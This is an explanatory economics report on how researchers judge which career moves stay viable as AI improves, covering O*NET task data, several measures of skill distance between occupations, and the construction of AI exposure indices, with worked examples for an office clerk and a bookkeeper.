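# Measuring which career transitions are robust to continuing AI automation

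## What it means for a career move to be robust to AI

A career transition is a move from one occupation to another, as when a bookkeeper becomes a payroll manager or a warehouse worker trains as an electrician. Economists have long measured how similar occupations are, partly to find out which of these moves are easy. More recently, they have also scored how much of each occupation's work AI could do. Researchers studying robust transitions combine the two measures to find out which moves will still be good when AI can do more than it does today. This matters most to people who lose a job involuntarily. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews studies that found these workers' earnings can stay depressed for more than a decade. Someone who retrains for an occupation that then shrinks may suffer that loss twice.

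### Occupations as bundles of tasks

An occupation is a category of jobs with similar duties, and official statistics give each one a code. Economists who study automation treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, because machines usually take over some of its tasks rather than the whole occupation at once.

Most of this research gets its tasks from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It contains data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks for that occupation, each with an importance score out of 100. Recording information in accounting software scores 94, checking figures for accuracy 92, receiving and banking cash and cheques 87, general office duties such as answering the telephone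 81, and keeping inventory records 64.

Task lists alone are not enough to compare a bookkeeper with a nurse. O\*NET's predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, had this weakness. Critics complained that it lacked a common language for describing different jobs, according to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010). O\*NET therefore links its task statements to some 2,000 detailed work activities, which it groups into 325 broader activities and then into 41 that apply to every occupation. On these 41, bookkeepers score 87 for working with computers, 20 for handling and moving objects, and 3 for repairing mechanical equipment. O\*NET also rates the skills, abilities and knowledge that each occupation requires. Because it scores every occupation on the same items, a researcher can compute how far apart any two are.

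The scores are less precise than they look. Job analysts rate the skills and people who hold the job rate the knowledge, often in small numbers. The National Center for O\*NET Development's *O\*NET Data Dictionary 30.3* (2026) gives an example in which 28 medical laboratory technologists rated how important knowledge of law and government is to their work. Their average was 2.52 on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 3.11, which includes both "somewhat important" and "important".

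The other problem with O\*NET is the age of its data, which matters because O\*NET is the main data source for a question about change. Each quarterly release updates only part of the database. According to O\*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release updated the data from job holders and experts for 208 of the 912 occupations that have such data, and added emerging tasks for 49. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, point out that O\*NET's surveys collect data slowly and were not designed for research on change over time.

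### What AI does to the bundle

In the standard economic model, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. The firm cannot skip any task. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives the example that welding the chassis is no substitute for fitting the brakes. When AI gets better or cheaper, three things can happen to workers.

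Some tasks pass from workers to machines, which reduces the need for labour. Workers do other tasks faster with better tools, so the firm can cut its prices, and if customers then buy much more, it may need as many workers as before or more. Technology also creates new tasks, such as those of app developers and drone pilots. The balance between these effects shifts over time. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attribute slow employment growth in the preceding three decades to faster automation, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. Workers can lose out even when the technology is mediocre, because a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker will still replace them but add too little productivity to create much demand for labour elsewhere.

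AI's effect on an occupation's pay depends on which tasks it automates. If it automates the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people qualify, and wages tend to rise. If it automates the expert tasks, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall. The same change that makes an occupation easier to move into may therefore also lower its pay.

### Exposure, automation and displacement

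Public debate often runs three different things together. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do, or people already use it for, an occupation's tasks. Automation happens when an employer actually hands a task to a machine. Displacement is a worker's involuntary loss of a job. (Theorists also speak of a "displacement effect", by which they mean tasks passing to machines, whether or not anyone is dismissed.)

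A task can be exposed to AI without being automated, and automating it does not always displace the worker. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in 2026, describes software that fills in online forms and updates customer records. Matching order forms with invoices, one of a bookkeeper's core tasks, is similar work, so it is exposed. Whether a firm automates it depends on cost, the law, and whether the owner trusts the software with the accounts. If the firm does automate it, the bookkeeper may spend the freed hours chasing discrepancies, or the firm may take on more clients, dismiss the bookkeeper, or wait for the bookkeeper to retire and hire no replacement. In that last case no one is displaced, but people hoping to move into bookkeeping have one fewer opening.

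Manning and Aguirre say that exposure may often be, at best, a necessary but not a sufficient condition for displacement by AI. It may not even be necessary. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that exposure scores describe tasks within the existing way of working, while the most powerful technologies change the way of working itself. For example, carrying paper vouchers between offices scores close to zero because a language model can't carry paper, but a clerk who does this would still lose the work if the offices stopped using paper vouchers.

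### Three tests for a move

A robust transition has to pass three tests. The worker can make the move. It pays acceptably. And demand for the destination lasts across the plausible capability scenarios, a capability scenario being an assumption about which tasks AI and robots can do by a given date. Write *o* for the origin, the occupation the worker leaves, *d* for the destination, and *s* for the scenario. The value of the move is then what the worker can expect to earn in the destination, minus the cost of getting there:

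$$V(o \to d \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_{d,t}(s)\; w_{d,t}(s)}{(1+r)^t} \; - \; C(o,d)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the worker holds a job in the destination in year *t*, *w* is the wage, *r* discounts later years, and *C* is the cost of moving (training, fees, and income lost during the move). The move is robust if *V* stays above some acceptable floor in every plausible scenario. A bookkeeper who still has a job might set the floor at the value of staying put, which also varies with the scenario. A bookkeeper who has already lost the job can't stay put and may have to set the floor lower.

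Choosing a robust move differs from picking the move with the best average. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bookkeeper needs at least $350,000 over ten years and is choosing between a similar desk job and a manual trade that requires long training. The figures are in thousands of dollars, after discounting.

| Scenario | Similar desk job | Manual trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | 500 − 5 = 495 | 480 − 60 = 420 |
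| AI agents take over much office work | 250 − 5 = 245 | 430 − 60 = 370 |
| Agents do so, and capable robots arrive | 250 − 5 = 245 | 280 − 60 = 220 |

Without the robot scenario, a bookkeeper who puts the chance of AI taking over office work at 30% expects 420 from the desk job and 405 from the trade. The desk job is better on average, but only the trade clears the floor in both remaining scenarios. With the robot scenario included, neither job clears the floor in every scenario. Whether a move counts as robust therefore depends heavily on which scenarios are considered.

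Economists estimate part of *C* with skill distance, which measures how much the skill or task profiles of two occupations differ. A shorter distance should mean less to learn and less experience thrown away. For *p* and *w*, which capture the effect of AI, the usual proxy is an exposure score. This proxy is loose because the scores leave out wages, prices and adoption costs, and each describes roughly one scenario, the AI its makers had in mind.

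Several things that decide whether a move works appear in neither measure:

- **Vacancies.** An occupation can be close in skills and low in exposure and still be hiring nobody, which makes *p* small from the start.
- **Licences.** Two occupations may share most of their activities while a licence that takes years to earn stands between them. A comparison of skill ratings will put *C* far too low. AI might itself shrink this barrier, by making it cheaper to prepare for licensing exams.
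- **Competition from other movers.** Basic task models assume that displaced workers slide straight into other work. In practice they search, wait, and compete with everyone else who had the same idea, which pushes down both *p* and *w*.

Competition is a problem for any method that recommends nearby occupations, because the easiest move for one displaced bookkeeper is also the easiest for most others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that an occupation closely connected to heavily affected ones may face more pressure than you would expect from its own exposure score, because workers from those occupations move in. Nearby occupations also tend to consist of similar tasks, so AI can probably do in the new job whatever it learned to do in the old one.

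### Why a fixed list of safe jobs is in doubt

In December 2026, AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an independent evaluator, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. In January it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in its test suite from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Models are less reliable at other desk work. When the research group Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, the best model scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November, two newer leading models still fell short of the standard Epoch sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Robots are much further behind.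 Ordinary people can't yet try a robot counterpart to ChatGPT (Newman, *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, 2026). Makers shipped about 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, but only 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehousing (古月, *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*, in the Chinese business outlet Caijing, 2026).

Moving into manual work and staying there may not be a safe long-term plan, because earlier advice about which work is safe from automation has aged badly. In a 2017 study of which occupations computers could take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne named creative intelligence as one of the bottlenecks to automation, but generative AI now writes and draws. Economists also used to divide work into routine tasks, which a programmer could reduce to rules, and non-routine tasks, which seemed much safer. AI models can pick up unwritten rules from examples, so being non-routine no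 longer protects office work much. A 2026 review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, warns that even robust conclusions about the current generation of AI could quickly become obsolete.

Today's low scores for manual occupations depend on robots remaining clumsy. An article in Caijing reports that Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, expects engineers to solve the hardest remaining problem, handling contact and touch, within one to three years. He sells robots, and the same article describes one brand's machines as producing 50 to 70% of a human's output, so his forecast may be too optimistic. Still, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* that venture investment in humanoid robot companies had reached that amount by late November, more than double the record set in 2025. These companies are short of training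 data, which may delay them for years. But a bookkeeper who retrains for manual work at 35 has about thirty years of work ahead, and even a pessimist about robots would hesitate to promise that the new job will be safe for that long.

Researchers have taken four approaches. Some look for safer moves from each occupation to others that need similar skills and are less exposed to AI. Others score how well workers could cope with displacement, given their savings, age, location and transferable skills. A third group simulates whole career paths and labour markets, in which workers compete for a limited number of vacancies and one move changes the options for the next. A large fourth group uses payrolls, surveys and job adverts to check whether the occupations with high exposure scores are the ones losing work.

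## How economists measure skill distance between occupations

Economists need a measure of the distance between two occupations to map safer career moves, score workers' adaptability and simulate whole careers. They have built such measures from records of past moves, task and skill profiles, job adverts, and lists of work activities. The example below compares these methods for an office clerk considering three other occupations. Its ratings are invented and run from 1 (hardly used) to 5 (essential).

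| Occupation | Writing | Record keeping | Caring | Manual dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerk | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claims clerk | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Community health worker | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dental assistant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

### Counting the moves people make

The oldest method judges how similar two occupations are by how often workers switch between them, so it needs no data on skills. If many office clerks become claims clerks, the two jobs probably have a lot in common. Shaw (1984) used this method in *A Formulation of the Earnings Function Using the Concept of Occupational Investment*, arguing that part of what a worker learns in one occupation carries over to the next.

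The simplest version of the calculation is a share:

$$P_{od} = \frac{T_{od}}{T_o}$$

Here *T<sub>od</sub>* is the number of people who moved from origin *o* to destination *d*, and *T<sub>o</sub>* is the number who left the origin for any other occupation. If 200 clerks leave and 30 become claims clerks, the share is 15%. The share makes big occupations look closer than they are, because they hire more people from everywhere. Economists therefore often compare it with the share they would expect if movers spread across occupations in proportion to the number of jobs in each. If claims clerks hold 1% of all jobs, 15% is fifteen times the expected share.

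The count of moves between two occupations has the advantage of reflecting licences, pay, employers' habits and everything else that helps or blocks a move, but it can't separate these factors. If few clerks become dental assistants, the count doesn't show whether they lack the skills, dislike the work or can't afford the course. It also misses good moves that hardly anyone has tried. And a researcher who defines closeness by moves can't then test whether people move to close occupations.

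Data on moves between occupations are also sparse. In *The Costs of Occupational Mobility*, Cortes and Gallipoli (2014) counted moves in the Current Population Survey, which interviews about 50,000 US households a month. Even after they grouped occupations broadly and added up each year's moves, about 12% of origin–destination pairs had no moves in a given year. Some recorded moves are coding errors. When a survey office codes a person's occupation afresh at each interview, someone who never changed jobs can seem to have switched occupations. The Current Population Survey reduced this problem in 1994, when interviewers began to carry forward the old code for people who said they still had the same job.

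### Comparing profiles of tasks and skills

The alternative is to describe each occupation as a list of numbers (a vector) and measure the gap between the lists. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, did this with a German survey of which of 19 tasks employees performed, such as repairing, selling, teaching and planning. The survey ran four times between 1979 and 1999, with about 30,000 respondents each time. For each of 64 occupations, they calculated the share of men who did each task. For example, 91.4% of teachers and 34.3% of bakers taught or trained others as part of their job.

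They then compared occupations by angular separation:

$$\text{AngSep}_{od} = \frac{\sum_j q_{jo}\, q_{jd}}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_{jo}^2 \;\sum_j q_{jd}^2}}, \qquad \text{distance}_{od} = 1 - \text{AngSep}_{od}$$

Here *q<sub>jo</sub>* is the share of workers in occupation *o* who do task *j*. Angular separation is the cosine of the angle between the two occupations' task vectors. It equals 1 when both occupations combine tasks in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no task in common.

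The same formula works on the clerk's ratings. Multiplying the clerk's ratings by the claims clerk's matching ratings and adding the products gives 4×4 + 5×5 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 47. The squared ratings sum to 46 for the clerk and 49 for the claims clerk, and the square root of 46×49 is about 47.5. Dividing 47 by 47.5 gives 0.99, so the distance is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The same steps give distances of 0.18 for the community health worker and 0.23 for the dental assistant.

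In the German data, the average distance between occupations was 0.24. The closest pair was paper and pulp processing with printing or typesetting, at 0.002, and the pair furthest apart was banking with unskilled construction work.

Angular separation depends only on the proportions among an occupation's skill ratings. An occupation rated (1, 2, 1, 1) is at distance zero from one rated (2, 4, 2, 2), although every rating in the second is twice as high. The measure is useful for judging whether two jobs involve the same mix of work, but this is a serious flaw when judging whether a junior can do a senior's job.

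Gathmann and Schönberg used the distances to find out how much of a worker's skill is specific to tasks, rather than specific to one occupation or useful in any job. They calculated each worker's "task tenure", the time spent in all occupations so far, with time in earlier occupations discounted by their distance from the current one. An office clerk with four years' experience who became a community health worker would start with a little over three years of task tenure. They then estimated how much pay rose with task tenure, time in the current occupation, and total experience, using social security records for more than 100,000 German employees.

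For university graduates who had lost a job because their plant closed, each year of task tenure added about 2.3% to pay. Ten years into a career, the average graduate had 6.19 years of task tenure, which had added about 14 percentage points to wages. Accumulated skill of all kinds had added 36%, so task tenure accounted for about 40% of the gain, which is the figure for graduates in the draft of Gathmann and Schönberg (2010). In the published version, they attribute up to 52% of overall wage growth to task-specific skill.

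These estimates rest on the assumption that a worker who moves a distance of 0.18 loses roughly a fifth of their task-specific skill. The distance is based on the angle between two vectors, which doesn't guarantee a loss of that size, and a different formula would imply different losses.

Another way to compare profiles is to first reduce many ratings to a few. Poletaev and Robinson (2008), in *Human Capital Specificity*, started from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O\*NET's predecessor, which rates jobs on more than 50 characteristics. Because many of these rise and fall together, they used factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated ones, and ended up with four basic skills. Under their simplest definition, a move changes a worker's "skill portfolio" if it changes the worker's main skill. The office clerk who becomes a claims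 clerk keeps the same portfolio, because the main skill in both jobs is record keeping. Becoming a community health worker changes it, because that job's main skill is caring. Becoming a dental assistant also changes it, because that job's two top skills are caring and dexterity. But if the dental assistant then moved again, there would be no clear main skill to compare with the new job's.

Robinson (2011), in *Occupational Mobility, Occupation Distance and Specific Human Capital*, replaced the yes-or-no rule with a continuous one. He rebuilt the four factors, which he interprets as something like general intelligence, fine motor skill, physical strength and vision, and measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between occupations:

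$$D_{od} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\, \Delta_i^2}$$

Here Δ<sub>i</sub> is the difference in factor *i*, and the weights *w* sum to one. With equal weights, *D* is 1 when the two occupations differ by one standard deviation on every factor. Unlike the angle, this distance grows when one occupation requires more of every factor.

Robinson also checked how much jobs vary within each occupation. The Dictionary describes 12,741 jobs, about 25 for each of the 500 or so occupations in the official statistics. Two jobs drawn at random from the same occupation were on average about half as far apart as two occupations drawn at random. A published distance between office clerks and dental assistants is therefore a distance between two averages, and a particular clerk's job may be much closer to dental assisting or much further from it.

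### Comparing the skills in job adverts

Employers post job adverts every day and name thousands of specific skills in them, so adverts are more current and more detailed than O\*NET. In *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways*, Dawson, Williams and Rizoiu (2020) used 8 million Australian adverts from 2012 to April 2020 for their SKILLS SPACE method. A data company had identified more than 11,000 skills in these adverts.

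It begins with how much a skill *s* stands out in an advert *j*. Economists who study trade use the same ratio, called revealed comparative advantage, to find out what a country specialises in:

$$RCA(j,s) = \frac{x(j,s)\,/\sum_{s'} x(j,s')}{\sum_{j'} x(j',s)\,/\sum_{j',s'} x(j',s')}$$

Here *x(j,s)* is 1 if the advert lists the skill and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an advert lists five skills, including claims handling and teamwork, so each makes up 20% of the list. If claims handling accounts for 1% of all skill mentions in the country, it scores 20. If teamwork accounts for 10%, it scores 2. Dawson and colleagues say that an advert makes "effective use" of a skill when the skill's score is at least 1.

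Next they measure how similar two skills are, by counting how often adverts use both effectively:

$$\theta(s_1,s_2) = \frac{\text{adverts that use both}}{\max(\text{adverts that use } s_1,\ \text{adverts that use } s_2)}$$

If 1,000 adverts use record keeping, 400 use claims handling and 300 use both, the similarity is 300/1,000, or 0.3. Finally, they pair every skill in one occupation with every skill in the other and take a weighted average of the similarities:

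$$\Theta(o,d) = \frac{\sum_{s_1 \in o}\sum_{s_2 \in d} w(s_1,o)\, w(s_2,d)\, \theta(s_1,s_2)}{\sum_{s_1 \in o}\sum_{s_2 \in d} w(s_1,o)\, w(s_2,d)}$$

The weight *w* is the skill's average revealed comparative advantage (RCA) score across the occupation's adverts, so the skills that set the occupation apart get the most weight. The distance between two occupations is 1 − Θ.

The method rates skills as similar when employers want them together, not when one can substitute for the other. Two rival accounting packages may rarely appear in the same advert, and so be rated far apart, although someone who knows one could learn the other in a week. An occupation is also usually at some distance from itself. If its adverts give equal weight to two skills with a similarity of 0.3, its similarity to itself is the average of 1, 1, 0.3 and 0.3, which is 0.65. The scores are good for ranking destinations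 from one origin, but 1 − Θ is not the share of skills a worker has to learn.

### Counting shared work activities

Mealy, del Rio-Chanona and Farmer (2020), in *What you do at work matters*, dropped ratings altogether. They took the middle level of O\*NET's list of activities, which had 332 entries at the time, and recorded only whether people in an occupation do each one. Surgeons and nurses both research healthcare issues; police officers don't. The similarity of two occupations depends on how many activities they share and how rare those activities are:

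$$\gamma_{od} = \min\left(\frac{\sum_w A_{ow}A_{dw}s_w}{\sum_w A_{ow}},\ \frac{\sum_w A_{ow}A_{dw}s_w}{\sum_w A_{dw}}\right), \qquad s_w = \frac{1}{\sum_i A_{iw}}$$

*A<sub>ow</sub>* is 1 if occupation *o* involves activity *w*, and *s<sub>w</sub>* is one divided by the number of occupations that involve it. Suppose the office clerk does 10 activities, the claims clerk does 20, and they share five. Four of the shared activities are common, each found in 200 occupations, and each adds 0.005 to the total. The fifth is found in only 10 occupations and adds 0.1, five times as much as the other four together. The total is 0.12, and the similarity is the smaller of 0.12/10 and 0.12/20, which is 0.006.

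Mealy and colleagues then turned the similarities into a network they call the Job Space. They kept the strongest set of links that joins all occupations without loops, and added every other link with a similarity above 0.005, about one standard deviation above the mean. The link between the office clerk and the claims clerk would just qualify. With a network, you can look for a route through intermediate jobs when the direct move is too large.

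The network has nine clusters, which follow the official job families closely without matching them exactly.

### What changes the answer

Every method involves seemingly minor choices that can change how the destinations rank. The table below shows how a few of these choices affect the clerk's three options. The scales differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Claims clerk | Community health worker | Dental assistant |
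|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, ratings as given | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Cosine, without the caring rating | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Cosine, with caring and dexterity counted three times | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Cosine, with ratings turned into percentiles | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Cosine, standardised ratings, halved | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Euclidean distance, equal weights | 0.50 | 1.94 | 2.29 |

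The choice of ratings matters most. If the ratings leave out caring skills, an office clerk will appear to have almost the same skills as a community health worker. Cortes and Gallipoli, who used 14 of the Dictionary's ratings for education and aptitudes, admit that their choice is "somewhat arbitrary", though they got similar results with other sets.

Giving rare skills more weight can change how occupations rank by distance. Suppose few occupations need much caring or dexterity, so the researcher gives those two skills triple weight. The dental assistant is then slightly closer to the office clerk than the community health worker is, because the clerk has a little dexterity and that overlap counts for more.

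Rescaling the ratings as percentiles has a subtler effect. On a five-point scale, most occupations may score about the same for caring, so that one point separates the low end from the middle. Percentiles widen the gaps where occupations cluster and narrow them elsewhere. In the table, the clerk's ratings fall at the 80th, 95th, 20th and 35th percentiles, the claims clerk's at the 80th, 95th, 50th and 35th, the community health worker's at the 55th, 45th, 90th and 10th, and the dental assistant's at the 25th, 45th, 90th and 85th. Here, rescaling doesn't change the order of the moves by distance, but it makes the two long moves look more than 50% longer.

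Standardising has a larger effect. Cortes and Gallipoli subtract the average occupation's score from each rating and divide by the standard deviation. Raw ratings are all positive, so any two occupations seem fairly similar. After standardising, one occupation can score below average where another scores above it, and the cosine can fall as low as −1, so they halve the distance to keep it between 0 and 1. If the average occupation scored (3, 3, 2, 3) and each standard deviation were one point, the clerk and the dental assistant would be near opposites.

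Mealy and colleagues ran the most direct test of these choices. They combined seven sets of O\*NET data with three similarity formulas and checked all 21 combinations against the moves people reported in the Current Population Survey from 2010 to 2017. (Whether people who make short moves do well out of them is a separate question.) These are the correlations with the share of leavers who went to each destination:

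| O\*NET data | Scaled correlation | Overlap | Overlap weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 332 intermediate work activities | 0.234 | 0.240 | 0.301 |
| 2,071 detailed work activities | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.196 |
| Knowledge ratings | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| Skill ratings | 0.041 | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| Ability ratings | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.034 |

Even the best combination explains only about 9% of the variation in where people went. Skill ratings, the obvious choice for measuring skill distance, explain less than 0.2%. Part of the unexplained variation must be noise, because the test covers some 215,000 pairs of occupations and a household survey records too few moves among them for any measure to predict well. But the noise was the same for every combination, so it doesn't explain why people's work activities predicted their next job much better than analysts' ratings of skills such as critical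 thinking.

### Moving up is harder than moving down

All the formulas that compare profiles, adverts or activities are symmetric, so they give the same distance from clerk to manager as from manager to clerk, even though the manager could probably do the clerk's job immediately. Robinson points out that a manager who loses a job and takes a more junior one can move the same measured distance as a colleague who is promoted in the opposite direction.

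Dawson and colleagues map sheet-metal workers and industrial designers as having very similar skills, and present design as an opportunity for sheet-metal workers whose jobs are at risk. But industrial design jobs usually require a degree. A designer moving into sheet-metal work would face a different and probably smaller obstacle, yet the measured distance is the same in both directions.

One remedy is to count only the skills the worker lacks. The claims clerk's job needs one more point of caring than the office clerk's and is otherwise the same, so the shortfall is 1 for an office clerk moving into claims and 0 for the reverse move. This method requires ratings of the *level* of a skill. The Dictionary of Occupational Titles has many such ratings, but the German survey mostly recorded whether people do a task at all, so a junior bookkeeper and a finance director who both do calculations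 look alike in its data. Robinson measured direction as well as distance and found that workers who lost their jobs typically moved down in skill, while movers in general stayed level or moved up a little.

Dawson and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real job changes from fake ones. They took 2,999 real changes from an Australian household survey and paired each with a fake one that had the same origin and a random destination. The classifier is a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the last, and its inputs are skill distance and features such as education, experience and pay in both occupations. It estimates a probability for each direction of a move, and rates a finance manager as more likely to become an accounting clerk than the reverse.

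The model that combined skill distance with other features correctly judged whether a job change was real 76% of the time, against 73% with skill distance alone and 74% with the other features alone. These accuracies make all three versions look better than they are, because about a third of the real job changes were between jobs in the same occupation. Someone who guessed "real" only when the two occupations were identical would already be right about two-thirds of the time. Using such probabilities as advice is also a problem, because a likely move isn't necessarily one to recommend. For example, a finance manager may well be likely to end up as an accounting clerk.

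The most fully developed directed measure is Cortes and Gallipoli's gravity model, borrowed from trade economics. Trade economists infer the cost of shipping goods between two countries from how much the countries trade, given their sizes and the distance between them. Cortes and Gallipoli similarly infer the cost of switching occupations from how many workers switch.

Each worker in the model starts in an occupation *o* and gets one offer from every occupation, including the current one. How well the worker fits each job is partly luck. The payoff from a destination *d* is its general attractiveness times the worker's fit, divided by a switching cost κ<sub>od</sub>, which is 1 for staying put and more than 1 for any move. Workers take the best payoff. With a suitable assumption about how luck varies (the Fréchet distribution, which describes the best of many draws), the number who move relative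 to the number who stay is:

$$\ln\frac{N_{od}}{N_{oo}} = S_d - S_o - \theta \ln \kappa_{od}$$

*S* is the attractiveness of each occupation. The parameter θ describes how much luck matters: when it is large, workers fit most jobs about equally well, so small costs deter a lot of moves. Cortes and Gallipoli estimate it from the spread of wages among young workers. They then break the cost into parts:

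$$\ln \kappa_{od} = \beta\, \text{dist}_{od} + \lambda_{od} + m_d + \varepsilon_{od}$$

The first part is task distance, which is still symmetric. The second is an extra cost for switching between broad groups, such as from routine office work to non-routine manual work, and it depends on which group the worker enters. The third, *m<sub>d</sub>*, is the general cost of entering the destination occupation, whatever the worker's previous occupation, and includes qualifications and training. Because of the last two parts, moving from one occupation to another can have a different cost from moving back.

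Cortes and Gallipoli compare the flows into and out of an occupation to tell whether it is unattractive or hard to enter. An occupation that few people leave is probably attractive, so if few people also enter it, something must be keeping them out. By this measure, health professions that assess and treat patients are attractive but hard to enter, while general administrative work is unattractive but easy to enter.

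Suppose that task distance multiplies the cost of moving between office clerk and dental assistant by 1.2 in either direction, and that the entry cost is 3 for dental assisting and 1.5 for clerical work (leaving out the cost of switching groups). Moving from clerk to dental assistant then has a cost of 1.2 × 3 = 3.6, and the reverse move has a cost of 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8.

In the real data, an increase of one standard deviation in task distance raised the cost of switching occupations by nearly 20%, but the costs of entering an occupation were far larger. For a teacher who moves into management, removing the task-related costs would raise the payoff by 2%, while removing all switching costs would nearly triple it. In the published version, Cortes and Gallipoli (2018) put the task-specific share at no more than 15% of the total cost for most pairs of occupations. If that is right, skill distance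 leaves out most of what makes a move difficult.

The exact share is open to doubt. The model assumes that everyone gets an offer from every occupation, so a shortage of vacancies shows up as an entry cost. It also assumes that a worker's fit with one occupation is unrelated to their fit with another. Gathmann and Schönberg instead assume that someone who is good at one job tends to be good at jobs with similar tasks. If they are right, part of what Cortes and Gallipoli count as the cost of distance is really talent, since good office clerks become claims clerks partly because they are good at that work too. *m<sub>d</sub>* is also the same for everyone, although becoming a nurse is surely easier for a dental hygienist than for a typist.

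### Distances change over time

Cortes and Gallipoli measured distance with ratings from 1991 and used it to explain moves up to 2012. That is safe only if the distances between occupations stay the same. Gathmann and Schönberg recalculated the German distances with each wave of the survey and found a correlation of about 0.7 over time. They consider this high, but many pairs could still have moved closer together or further apart within two decades.

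Technology is one cause of changes in skill distance. *Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility* (Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli, 2026) uses job adverts to track the spread of digital work during the 2010s, and a gravity framework to study its effect on moves between occupations. Most occupations became more digital, but skill distances shrank for some pairs and grew for others. So even a perfect measurement of the clerk's distance to each destination could become outdated, because the technology that threatens the clerk's job can also change those distances.

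## How indices of AI exposure are built

Skill distance helps to estimate what it costs a worker to get into an occupation. To estimate what AI might do to the work there, researchers use exposure indices, and they build most of them in the same way. They break each occupation into items such as tasks, activities or abilities, score every item for AI, and take a weighted average:

$$E_o = \sum_i w_{oi}\, x_i$$

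Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the score of item *i*, and *w<sub>oi</sub>* is its weight in occupation *o*. The weights in each occupation add up to 1. A clerk whose work is 60% tasks scored 1 and 40% tasks scored 0 gets 0.6. The result depends on which items the researchers choose, who or what scores them, what question the rater answers, and how capable an AI the rater imagines.

### Indices from before ChatGPT

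Frey and Osborne, whose 2017 study had circulated since 2013, skipped the averaging and scored whole occupations. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. Then they picked nine O\*NET ratings for things they expected machines to find hard. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, list them: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others, originality, fine arts, finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in awkward positions. A statistical model learned from the 70 labels how these ratings relate to automation, and then estimated a probability for all 702 occupations in the data:

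$$P(\text{automatable} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}, \qquad \text{similarity}(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here *x* is an occupation's nine ratings and *f* is a smooth function that the model fits to the labels. The similarity formula gives occupations with similar ratings similar values of *f*, and ℓ controls how quickly this similarity declines as the ratings diverge. If the experts labelled a data-entry job automatable, a bookkeeping job with similar ratings would get a high probability of automation.

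The probabilities range from 0.003 to 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so many occupations have a probability close to 0 or 1. They depend on the bottlenecks to automation that the researchers chose in 2013, including originality, which is less of a bottleneck now because of generative AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) scored smaller units. They asked workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower to rate 2,069 detailed work activities for their "suitability for machine learning". The 23 questions covered whether a machine can read the output, whether data exist to learn from, how routine the activity is, how much is at stake, and so on. The occupation's score averages the answers in three steps:

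$$E_o=\sum_{t} w_{ot}\;\frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a\in A_t}\;\frac{1}{23}\sum_{q=1}^{23} r_{aq}$$

Here *r<sub>aq</sub>* is the rating of activity *a* on question *q*, from 1 to 5, *A<sub>t</sub>* is the set of activities that belong to task *t*, and *w<sub>ot</sub>* is the importance of the task in the occupation. When Steele and Cruz recalculated the index for 872 occupations, the scores ranged only from 2.83 to 3.91, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Averaging so many ratings reduces the differences between scores. An activity that gets 1 instead of 5 on a single question loses just 4/23, or 0.17 points, even if that low rating means a machine can't do the activity.

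Michael Webb (2020) used patents instead of raters. He extracted verb–object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in about 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions. By AI he meant supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from success and failure. The score is:

$$E_o=\sum_{p} w_{op}\, f_p$$

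Here *f<sub>p</sub>* is the percentage of pairs in the patent titles that match pair *p*, and the weight depends on how frequent, important and relevant the task is in the occupation. Suppose "diagnose disease" makes up 0.5% of the patent pairs. An occupation scores 0.25 if that pair carries half the weight and its other pairs match none of the patent pairs. Actual scores run from 0 to 1.49. Patents are strong evidence of what inventors are working on, but Steele and Cruz point out that developers tend to patent inventions that involve hardware, so the index gives less emphasis to tasks that a language model can do.

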